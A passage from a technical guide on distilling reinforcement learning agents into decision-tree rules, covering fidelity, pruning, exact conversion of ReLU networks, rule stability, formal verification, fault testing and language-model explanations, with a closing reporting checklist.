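$$J(\pi) - J(T) \le O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{\log_2(L+1)-1}}\;Q_{\max}\right).$$

Here $J$ is the average return, $\varepsilon$ is the average cosine distance between each observation's Q-values and the centre of its group, and $Q_{\max}$ is the length of the longest Q-value vector. With $\varepsilon$ unchanged, going from 7 leaves to 63 lowers the bound by only 37%. But more leaves also allow smaller groups, which should reduce $\varepsilon$. Because the $O$ omits a constant factor, an analyst can't calculate from the formula how many points a particular tree might lose.

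A small $\varepsilon$ doesn't ensure that the tree and the agent choose the same actions. Suppose the Q-values for right, grab and left are 13, 12 and 11 in one state and 12, 13 and 11 in another. The agent moves right in the first and grabs in the second, but the cosine distance between the two sets of Q-values is only about 0.002. The method would likely put both states in the same leaf, where the tree has to choose one action for both. A single wrong choice loses 1 point, which is acceptable for control, but the rule misdescribes one of the agent's decisions.

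The results for return are mixed. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, a tree with 64 nodes earned 777 after training on 80,000 samples, while the best of the three other methods earned 453. With 800,000 samples, the tree earned 459, while plain CART earned 461 and a random forest earned 490. Chen and colleagues take the better result with less data as a sign that their method needs fewer samples, but they don't explain why ten times as much data would make it worse. The boundaries in their trees are weighted sums, so even a tree with few leaves can be hard to read.

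### Growing a large tree and pruning it

If a tree is too small to match the agent, letting it grow can help. Ringer and Tokic allowed up to 1,024 leaves and compared each tree's reward with that of the agent it copied. The two were close in simple tasks. In HalfCheetah, where a simulated two-legged robot has to run, the tree's reward was 5,023 and the agent's was 8,898. For a walking robot, the tree's was 1,815 and the agent's was 3,917. Even more than a thousand rules, which is far too many to read, may not be enough to reproduce what an agent does.

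In LunarLander, the tree scored 233 and the agent only 149. Ringer and Tokic suggest that the agent was overfitted and that the simpler tree generalised better. If so, the tree would be the better controller. It is still suspect as an explanation of the agent, because it must make different decisions somewhere to score so much higher.

They then pruned the trees in three ways. The first cuts off everything below a certain depth. The second turns a node into a leaf when nearly all its records have the same action. The third, described earlier, removes rarely visited nodes as long as the reward doesn't fall too far. After each step, they merged neighbouring leaves that had the same action.

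The second method can remove rare but important rules. Suppose a node covers 95 decisions to keep speed and 5 to brake, and the next test separates them perfectly. The node's Gini impurity is 1 − 0.95² − 0.05² = 0.095. With a threshold of 0.1, pruning replaces the node with a leaf that always outputs "keep speed".

The third method usually kept the reward highest, but its limit applies to each step separately. If each removal may lower the reward by 5% of the original tree's reward, ten removals can lower it by half, unless the analyst sets a higher minimum. The reward can also rise again as the tree shrinks. In LunarLander with continuous actions, it fell from 237 at 1,024 leaves to 164 at 126 leaves, then rose to 206 at 32 leaves. The 32-leaf tree is the easiest to read, but Ringer and Tokic report only reward and leaf count, so their results don't show whether it recovered by playing differently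 from the agent.

When the tree is meant as an explanation, the limit on pruning should apply to fidelity, which is also easier to check. Replacing a branch with a single leaf changes the tree's action only in states that reach that branch, so fidelity on the agent's visited states can fall by at most the share of those states that reach it. Removing a branch that covers 0.1% of decisions lowers fidelity by at most 0.1 percentage points, though removing 100 such branches could lower it by 10. The analyst can calculate the exact loss from recorded decisions without running the tree in the environment. Agreement on each action needs its own limit, so that pruning doesn't remove rare actions.

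### Rewriting the network exactly as a tree

For many networks, a decision tree can reproduce the agent's policy exactly. The most common type of hidden unit, called a *ReLU*, computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. If the result is positive, the unit is on and outputs that result. Otherwise it is off and outputs zero. Once we know which units are on, the network's output is a linear formula of its inputs. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) proves that for every feedforward network of these units, there is a tree with a linear formula in each leaf that gives the same output for every input.

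Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023), in *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers*, build such trees for networks that choose the action with the highest score. Their algorithm applies these rules at each node:

1. If some hidden unit could still be either on or off for the inputs that reach the node, split on that unit.
2. If all hidden units are settled but more than one action could still have the highest score, split on which of two actions scores higher.
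3. If the same action always wins, make a leaf.

Suppose a driving network receives the car's speed $v$ and the gap $g$ to the car ahead, both on the same scale. Its only hidden unit outputs $h = \max(0, v - g)$. The score for keeping speed is always 1, and the score for braking is $2h$.

The tree first tests whether $v - g$ is greater than 0. If it isn't, the unit is off and braking scores 0, so the network keeps its speed. If it is, braking scores $2(v - g)$, which is higher than the score of 1 for keeping the speed when $v - g$ is greater than 0.5. Two of the tree's three leaves keep the speed. Merging those two gives a single exact rule: the network brakes if the speed exceeds the gap by more than 0.5, and otherwise keeps its speed.

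Each additional hidden unit doubles the number of possible on-off patterns, so 10 units have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns and 20 have more than a million. Chang and colleagues leave out the patterns that can't occur. They prove that the size of their tree grows polynomially with the width of the widest hidden layer, whereas trees from earlier exact methods could grow exponentially.

But polynomial growth can still produce an enormous number of regions when there are many inputs. Each unit in the first hidden layer divides the input space along a straight boundary. With 256 units, the layer can create at most 32,897 regions for two inputs, as in mountain car, and about 400 trillion for eight, as in LunarLander. A second hidden layer can divide these regions further. *The Power of Typed Affine Decision Structures* (2023) notes that the number of linear regions a network can represent grows exponentially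 with its number of neurons.

*Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks* (Lee and Jaakkola, 2019) describes a special type of network in which $M$ neurons can represent an oblique tree with $2^M$ leaves. The network can store the tree compactly because many branches share the same parameters, but a printed list of rules has to write out every branch.

Exact trees can still be useful for formal verification. Chang and colleagues found that it ran up to 21 times faster on the tree than on the original network for mountain car, and twice as fast for cart-pole. An exact tree describes every decision the agent makes, but it also has rules for regions the agent never enters, so a person trying to read it would first have to discard most of the leaves. Recording 10,000 decisions identifies at most 10,000 leaves that the agent uses, which is still too many to read, and each one involves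 weighted sums.

### Checking whether the rules survive a refit

The rules of even a high-fidelity tree may depend on which episodes the analyst happened to record. At each node, the algorithm that builds the tree chooses the test that scores best, but the second-best test may score only slightly worse. A few different episodes can change which test it chooses, and then everything below that node may change too. Some newer methods add further randomness. ORCAID, for example, draws random boundaries and adds noise to its training states, so two runs on the same agent can produce different rules.

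An analyst can measure this instability:

1. From the training episodes, draw the same number at random with replacement, and fit a new tree with the same settings. Repeat this 100 times.
2. Run one set of new episodes from the agent through the original tree and all 100 refitted ones.
3. For each original rule, find the rule in each refitted tree that has the same action and covers the most similar set of decisions.
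4. Divide the number of decisions that both rules cover by the number that at least one covers. Count the rule as recurring if the result is at least 0.8, and report how many of the 100 trees contain it.

Suppose an original rule covers 1,000 decisions, its closest match covers 1,050, and both cover 980 of the same decisions. The overlap is 980 of the 1,070 decisions that either rule covers, or 92%. This is above the 80% threshold, so the rule counts as recurring. The threshold is arbitrary, and it is worth checking whether a stricter one changes the result.

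Comparing the decisions that rules cover, rather than their written conditions, avoids mistaking a change in wording for a change in the rule. The corridor robot's lamp is lit whenever it carries the parcel, so half of the refitted trees might test whether the lamp is lit and the other half whether the robot is carrying the parcel. Each written version of the rule would then appear in only half the trees, even though both versions cover the same decisions. The change in wording is still worth reporting because it shows that the two inputs are interchangeable in the data.

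Resampling whole episodes also shows which rules depend on very few episodes. If all the records behind a rule come from one episode, about 37% of the resamples will omit that episode, and the rule will probably be missing from the trees fitted to them. If the records come from five episodes, fewer than 1% of the resamples will omit all five.

For trees trained with DAgger or VIPER, the analyst has to repeat the whole procedure, including the episodes the tree plays itself. Each run collects different states, and refitting only the final tree to resampled data would miss that variation.

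The printed list can show each rule's coverage, accuracy, and the share of refits in which it recurs. It is better to mark unstable rules than to delete them, because deleting them all would leave some of the agent's decisions without a rule.

A rule can appear in every refitted tree and still be wrong. The misleading rule for turning at a breeze in Wumpus World comes from missing inputs. Every refitted tree would lack the same inputs, so nearly all of them would probably contain the rule.

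## Deciding what the extracted rules may be used for

The harm a wrong rule does depends on what people use it for. The Wumpus World rule for turning at a breeze misleads a reader who wants to understand the agent, but it does little harm to someone who only wants ideas for tests, since a bad idea wastes one test. Analysts should therefore choose a use first, then collect the evidence it requires.

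### Explaining the agent

The title of Tom Bewley's 2020 paper, *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box*, names two uses for extracted rules. A white box is a model that people can read, such as a small tree. Someone building a white box agent wants rules that perform well, and can discard the network afterwards. Someone interpreting a black box still uses the network to choose actions, and wants rules that show what it does, including its mistakes.

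Bewley took the distinction from Zhou's 2004 argument about classifiers. Zhou contrasted fidelity with task accuracy, which measures how well the readable model's answers match the correct ones. (The accuracy of a rule is a different measure, which compares the rule with the agent.) Where the network is wrong, the readable model can't both copy it and give the correct answer. Zhou concluded that no realistic application needs a compromise, so people should pursue one aim and drop the other.

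An agent has no list of correct actions to learn from, so Bewley replaces task accuracy with expected return. Expected return can still conflict with fidelity to the agent's policy. If a driving agent brakes sharply under every bridge, for example, a tree that omits this habit drives better than the agent but doesn't show readers the fault.

Even when the aim is explanation, a closed-loop test, in which the tree chooses the actions, is an easy way to find omissions in the rules. Running the Wumpus World rules by hand showed at once that they omit the step out of the first cell, which the 70% fidelity figure doesn't reveal. Bewley argues that someone who wants to explain an agent shouldn't let the tree act at all, just as nobody would field analysis software to win a football match. That seems too strict, although it is a mistake to choose between trees by their return when the aim is explanation.

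When the rules are used to explain the agent, the main evidence is their fidelity to it on the states it visits, along with agreement on each action, the coverage and accuracy of each rule, and a list of frequent decisions that no rule describes. Bewley also allows measuring fidelity only on states that matter to a particular question. If the question is when the agent brakes, the test should include many situations in which it brakes or nearly does.

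### Whether an approximate explanation is good enough

Some researchers reject this approach when the stakes are high. Bewley cites a 2019 paper by Cynthia Rudin in support of removing the black box in such cases. The objection to explaining it instead is that rules that always matched the agent could replace it, and if they don't always match, some of them are wrong and a reader who has only the rules can't tell which.

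Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) make the opposing case in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*. They accept that no explanation fitted after the fact is guaranteed to show how the agent really decides, but argue that an explanation only has to be faithful enough to be useful for its purpose and audience. People predict what other people, pets and robots will do from rough mental models, which help even though they are partly wrong.

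The reply answers the objection only if readers know where the tree's errors are. If they know that the motorway tree never brakes, they can rely on its rules for ordinary driving and ignore them on braking. They can't work this out from the overall fidelity of 94.6% alone.

Even known error rates don't help much in explaining a single serious event. A rule that is right in 95% of similar cases may be wrong in that one. To find out why the agent failed to brake before a crash, an investigator therefore has to recover the recorded input, change parts of it and query the agent itself.

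### Replacing the agent

If the tree replaces the network, differences between the two no longer affect the explanation. The tree's rules now determine the actions, so any mistake in a rule is also a mistake in the policy.

Körner, Pasterk and colleagues (2025) extracted rules for this purpose in *Simulation-based generation of heuristics for decision-making in stochastic environments*. The task was to decide what a simulated factory should produce when both production and customer demand vary widely. They trained a deep Q-network, extracted a tree with VIPER, and pruned it to shorten the rules and make them less sensitive to random variation. They report that the rules matched the network and outperformed expert rules across three scenarios.

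The comparison with experts is weaker than it sounds because Körner and colleagues produced the expert rules themselves. They took sensible existing rules and repeatedly adjusted them in the simulation, as they thought an expert would. Experienced planners might have written better rules. All the tests also took place in simulation, so a factory would still need to run its own trial.

If a readable policy is the goal, analysts can also skip the agent. Vos and Verwer (2024), in *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, present an algorithm called DTPO that trains a tree directly by trial and error. The tree starts as a single leaf in which every action has the same probability. DTPO then repeats three steps, 1,500 times in their experiments:

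1. Let the tree act for 10,000 steps, and estimate the *advantage* of each action taken, meaning how much better it turned out than expected in that state.
2. Compute new target probabilities that favour actions with a positive advantage.
3. Fit a new tree to these targets, and keep it if it improves the objective.

For a step in which the tree took action $a$ in state $s$ with advantage $\hat A$, the new targets are

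$$Y = \sigma\big(l + \eta\,\nabla L(l)\big), \qquad L(l) = \frac{\sigma(l)_a}{\pi(a \mid s)}\,\hat A,$$

where $l$ contains the logarithms of the old probabilities, $\sigma$ turns such numbers back into probabilities that add up to one, and $\eta$ is the step size, here 1. If two actions each had a probability of 50% and the chosen one has an advantage of 1, its target rises to 73%. A neural network helps to estimate the advantages during training, but it plays no part in the finished policy. Every tenth round, DTPO tests a version of the tree that always takes the most probable action in each leaf. At the end it returns the best of these versions.

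Vos and Verwer limited all trees to 16 leaves and compared them with two kinds of neural agent: a deep Q-network and a network trained with PPO, a common method that adjusts action probabilities directly. The table shows average returns (higher is better) on four control tasks.

| Task | VIPER tree | DTPO tree | Deep Q-network | PPO network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 367 | 494 | 306 | 493 |
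| CartPole with swing-up | 444 | 414 | 599 | 517 |
| Acrobot | −87 | −85 | −66 | −79 |
| Pendulum (discrete actions) | −207 | −628 | −154 | −149 |

VIPER needs a good teacher, and the deep Q-networks did badly on CartPole. DTPO, which doesn't need a teacher, matched the best network there but failed badly on Pendulum, where VIPER came fairly close to the networks. In four of the 17 environments that Vos and Verwer tested, one of the two tree methods beat both networks. So a readable policy sometimes performs no worse than the networks, but it is worth trying both methods.

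If the tree will replace the agent, the evidence for it is its return in many new episodes, compared with the returns of the agent and of a simple rule already in use. The test has to use the final tree, after all pruning and editing, and enough episodes for the rule of three to give a low upper bound on the rate of rare disasters. The tree doesn't need fidelity to the agent. But if the network remains as a backup for difficult cases, the rules explain only the tree's decisions.

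### Proving that the agent is safe

Programs can check a tree more easily than a neural network, but a proof that the tree is safe doesn't establish that the network is safe, because a single different action can lead the network into a situation that the tree never enters. A failure of the tree also doesn't mean that the network will fail. Bastani and colleagues found that their Pong tree missed balls that the original network returned.

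*Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (June 2026) shows how much such a proof can contribute in practice. In its main experiment, five simulated drones must find three targets on a 20×20 grid. Each drone can stay in place or move in one of four directions, and sends one of 128 possible messages to nearby drones.

For each drone, the researchers used one of the depth-15 trees described earlier, with about 1,800 leaves and a fidelity of 97.9%. With the drones' 14 raw observations as inputs, fidelity was only 78.2%, and it rose as the researchers added features for distances, messages and progress on the task.

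They then translated the trees into a model for PRISM, a program that calculates the probability of events in a random process. To keep the model small, they analysed collisions for two drones at a time and represented the other drones by movement statistics from 1,000 recorded episodes. The probability of any collision is at most the sum over all pairs,

$$P(\text{any collision}) \le \sum_{i<j} P(\text{drones } i \text{ and } j \text{ collide}),$$

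which has ten terms for five drones. The whole check took 52 minutes.

The trees met 16 of 18 requirements, including all five on safety. The researchers also ran the original networks for 10,000 episodes and measured six of the 18 properties. The table lists those six and three others.

| Property | Requirement | Trees, calculated | Networks, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any collision | at most 1% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
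| Boundary violation | at most 5% | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| Safe distance kept throughout | at least 95% | 97.2% | 97.8% |
| Deadlock | at most 2% | 0.8% | – |
| Drones stay connected | at least 90% | 94.3% | – |
| At least one target captured | at least 95% | 97.8% | 98.4% |
| All targets captured in 200 steps | at least 50% | 43.8% | 48.2% |
| Coordinated capture | at least 75% | 82.4% | 86.1% |
| Drones take different roles | at least 75% | 68.8% | – |

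The researchers state that they verified an approximation of the networks, not the networks themselves. They claim, based on the simulation, that the safety results transfer to the networks to within 0.6 percentage points. The published comparison covers only three of the five safety properties. They describe the differences as within the 95% intervals, but in all three cases the tree's reported value lies just outside the network's interval. The differences are still small, and they are in the harmless direction because the networks did slightly better than the trees.

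But the simulation would have supported the same conclusion without any trees. About 20 collisions in 10,000 episodes are enough to show that the networks' collision rate is well below 1%. The trees add a way to look for the causes of collisions. The researchers suggest following the paths to leaves where collisions are likely, which gives fragments of 8 to 15 nodes that a person can read.

The calculated probabilities also depend on the movement statistics for the other drones, which the researchers estimate could introduce an error of up to 0.08 percentage points per pair. For seven drones, which form 21 pairs, they add this up to 1.68 points and describe the total as still well below the 1% limit. But adding 1.68 points to the calculated collision probability of 0.41% gives a worst case of 2.09%. The same calculation for five drones gives 1.1%, which is also over the limit.

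The study includes a formula for how far a safety result can carry over. If the tree reaches a bad state with probability $\hat p$, disagrees with the network in a share $\varepsilon$ of decisions, and acts for $H$ steps, then the network's probability $p$ satisfies

$$p \le \hat p + H\varepsilon.$$

The tree and the network behave identically until their first disagreement, and the probability of any disagreement in $H$ steps is at most $H\varepsilon$. With 200 steps and 2.1% disagreement, this bound is 4.2, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1, as the researchers acknowledge. Guaranteeing a collision rate below 1% would require the tree to disagree with the network on at most one decision in about 28,600. With five drones, each of which can disagree, the limit is closer to one in 143,000.

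Where the disagreements occur matters too. The researchers found that 7% of them happened when another drone was within two cells, which is about 0.15% of all decisions. If drones are that close together in only 1% of all decisions, the tree disagrees with the agent in about 15% of the decisions where a collision is most likely.

A proof about the tree also holds for the network if the two choose the same action in every state the tree can reach from the permitted starting positions. Both begin in the same state and take the same action, so they reach the same next states with the same probabilities, and this continues to the end of the episode. States the tree can't reach don't matter. In a small task, a program can list the reachable states and query the network in each one. An exact tree, such as those Chang and colleagues build, automatically meets the condition.

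A weaker condition is also enough, which is that the analyst can identify a set of states certain to contain every disagreement between the tree and the network. The program can then assume the worst possible action in each of these states, and if the tree still passes, so does the network. This condition is difficult to meet because a sample of recorded decisions can't establish that the set contains every disagreement. The multi-agent researchers propose a statistical version that replaces their estimated probabilities with ranges. They expect this to raise the calculated collision bound from 0.3% to about 0.8%. The new bound would hold only with a stated level of confidence and, like the original, only for drones that start in random positions.

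Bewley raised a related doubt about VIPER in 2020. VIPER trains the tree largely on states from the tree's own play, so an analysis of the tree may not apply to the states the network visits. The simplest solution is to let the tree act instead of the network. A monitor that substitutes the tree's action whenever the two disagree has the same effect, because the action taken is always the tree's.

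### Finding faults in the agent

Rules can be useful for testing an agent even if many of them are wrong, because the test takes place in the environment. Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues present one such testing method, LEGIBLE, in *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement*. It assumes that an agent may have learned a sensible rule for one situation but not for similar ones.

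The method has four steps:

1. **Mine rules.** Record 600 episodes and search them for conditions under which the agent takes a particular action or avoids one. An avoided action is the one with the lowest Q-value. Keep rules with an accuracy of at least 90% and a coverage of at least 1%.
2. **Generalise them.** Apply symmetries that a person has specified. In Pac-Man, a rule about moving north also yields rules for east, south and west.
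3. **Enforce each family of rules.** Run the agent again, but make it follow the rules whenever they apply. If they only forbid actions, the agent takes its best remaining one.
4. **Compare the rewards.** If the agent earns significantly more with the rules than without them, the agent has a weakness that the rules correct.

In one Pac-Man level, RIPPER, an algorithm that learns rules directly, produced a rule to avoid moving north when there was a wall to the north and no food in that direction. Enforcing the equivalent rules in all four directions raised the agent's score, so the agent had apparently not learned to avoid every useless push against a wall. Rules extracted from a decision tree can be tested the same way.

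Tappler and colleagues tested agents in six Pac-Man levels and five driving tasks. Between 5% and 16% of the mined rule families exposed a weakness, depending on the environment. In Pac-Man, randomly generated rules exposed one in at most 4% of tests. But in three of the driving tasks, random rules exposed more weaknesses than mined rules, so the symmetries may not have suited those tasks.

Some of these discoveries are probably due to chance. The significance threshold was 5%, so rules with no effect would still appear to help in 2.5% to 5% of tests. The lowest detection rate, 5% in one driving task, is at the top of that range. An analyst should repeat each promising test with new episodes before reporting a fault.

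Combining the helpful rules gave larger and more convincing gains. In one driving task, the average reward rose from 48.1 to 193.8, while training the agent for twice as long raised it only to 74.3. In the original Pac-Man level, the average reward rose from 1,590.5 to 2,013.6, and longer training didn't help.

This use needs the least evidence that the rules match the agent's policy. If a mined rule misdescribes the agent, the result is a test that finds no fault or an improvement with the wrong explanation. Checking the original rule's accuracy on new episodes guards against the wrong explanation. But finding no faults isn't evidence that the agent has none, because the method tests only habits common enough to produce a rule and only the symmetries someone thought of.

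### Putting the rules into words

Many people would rather read a sentence than a path through a tree. Zhang and colleagues use a language model to explain the agent's actions in words. They fit a tree with DAgger, take the path that applies in the current state, and give the language model that path, the agent's action, and a description of the task.

The tree's errors can pass into the text in two ways. If the tree chooses a different action from the agent, the language model has to explain the agent's action using the path's reasons for another, and it may well invent a connection. If the tree chooses the same action as the agent but for the wrong reason, the text repeats that reason. For the corridor robot with the lamp, it could say that the robot moves left because the lamp is lit. The prompt would contain nothing to correct this, so a better language model wouldn't solve the problem.

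Zhang and colleagues tested their explanations on hand-written policies, so they knew which strategy each one followed. In one task, a simulated rescue worker could either search every room first or clear rubble as soon as it found some. They chose 20 situations in which both strategies lead to the same next action. When the worker was following the search strategy, explanations based on the tree identified that strategy in 90% of cases. Explanations based on recorded states and actions never did, because the language model treated clearing rubble first as the default for a rescue worker.

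The tree can correct a language model's assumptions, at least when the tree copies the policy well. The tests used a short hand-written policy, which is probably easier to copy than a neural agent's, and older language models such as GPT-4, so the error rates may be quite different for a neural agent and a current language model.

Readers can't be expected to catch errors in the extracted rules. In a 29-person study, participants predicted the agent's next action more accurately with tree-based explanations than with no explanation. But there was no significant relation between the statements they marked as false and the ones that were actually false. Some participants noticed that an explanation didn't fit the agent's strategy and still liked it at least as much as the alternative.

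*Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (Terra, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) checks textual explanations by turning them back into rules. A user asks a question such as "when will you uptilt?" about an agent that adjusts mobile phone antennas, and a language model translates it into a database query. An algorithm then groups the matching records and finds the conditions they share, and a fixed template turns these conditions into a sentence. Terra and colleagues also tried three language models for the last step, but the models left out information and made mistakes.

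Because the sentence follows a template, a program can convert it back into rules and score them. The scores include the share of states that no rule covers, the number of conditions that appear under more than one action, fidelity and return. The text has the same fidelity as the rules, so at 80%, the agent's action differs from the one in the text in one out of five recorded decisions. Terra and colleagues computed fidelity on the same records they used to produce the text, so it is probably lower on new episodes.

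Their results for the antenna agent also illustrate Zhou's argument. The number of levels is how many categories, such as "low" and "high", the method divides each measurement into.

| Rules from the text | Fidelity | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Two levels, adjusted to reduce conflicts | 70.4% | 10.88 |
| Two levels, older method | 72.0% | 10.54 |
| Six levels | 78.9% | 9.94 |
| Six levels, adjusted for fidelity | 80.2% | 10.10 |
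| Original agent | – | 11.08 |

The rules with the lowest fidelity earned the highest reward of the four sets. Terra and colleagues therefore recommend six levels for explaining the agent and two for replacing it. The differences in reward are small, and some may be due to chance.

Before using a tree's rule to explain an agent's action, the analyst should check that the tree and the agent choose the same action in that state. If they don't, the analyst should not produce an explanation. Any explanation should give the rule's coverage and accuracy, so that readers know whether the rule describes a strong or slight tendency in the agent's behavior.

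### What a published rule set should report

Every published rule set should include:

- its intended use, and whether the network or the tree will make the decisions
- how the agent chooses its actions, and whether exploration was off during recording
- the number of recorded episodes, their starting conditions, and the share of training states that came from the agent's play, the tree's play and artificial inputs
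- the inputs that the agent receives but the tree doesn't, with an estimate of the fidelity ceiling
- fidelity on new episodes of the agent, with an interval calculated by episode, the score of a single-leaf tree, and agreement on each action
- the coverage and accuracy of each rule on those episodes, with an upper bound for rules that never applied
- the most frequent decisions that no rule states, and how often the agent makes them
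- the size of the tree, any pruning or editing by hand, and how often each rule recurs when the analyst refits the tree
- the complete rules in a form that a program can run, after a check that exactly one rule applies to every input

Some uses require more:

- for a replacement, the returns of the final tree, the agent and a simple alternative from the same starting conditions, with a bound on rare failures
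- for a safety proof, the exact policy and model of the environment that it covers, and the condition under which it transfers to any other policy
- for a reported fault, the result of a repeat test on the agent itself with new episodes
- for an explanation in words, whether the tree and the agent agreed in the state it describes, and which parts of the text a language model wrote
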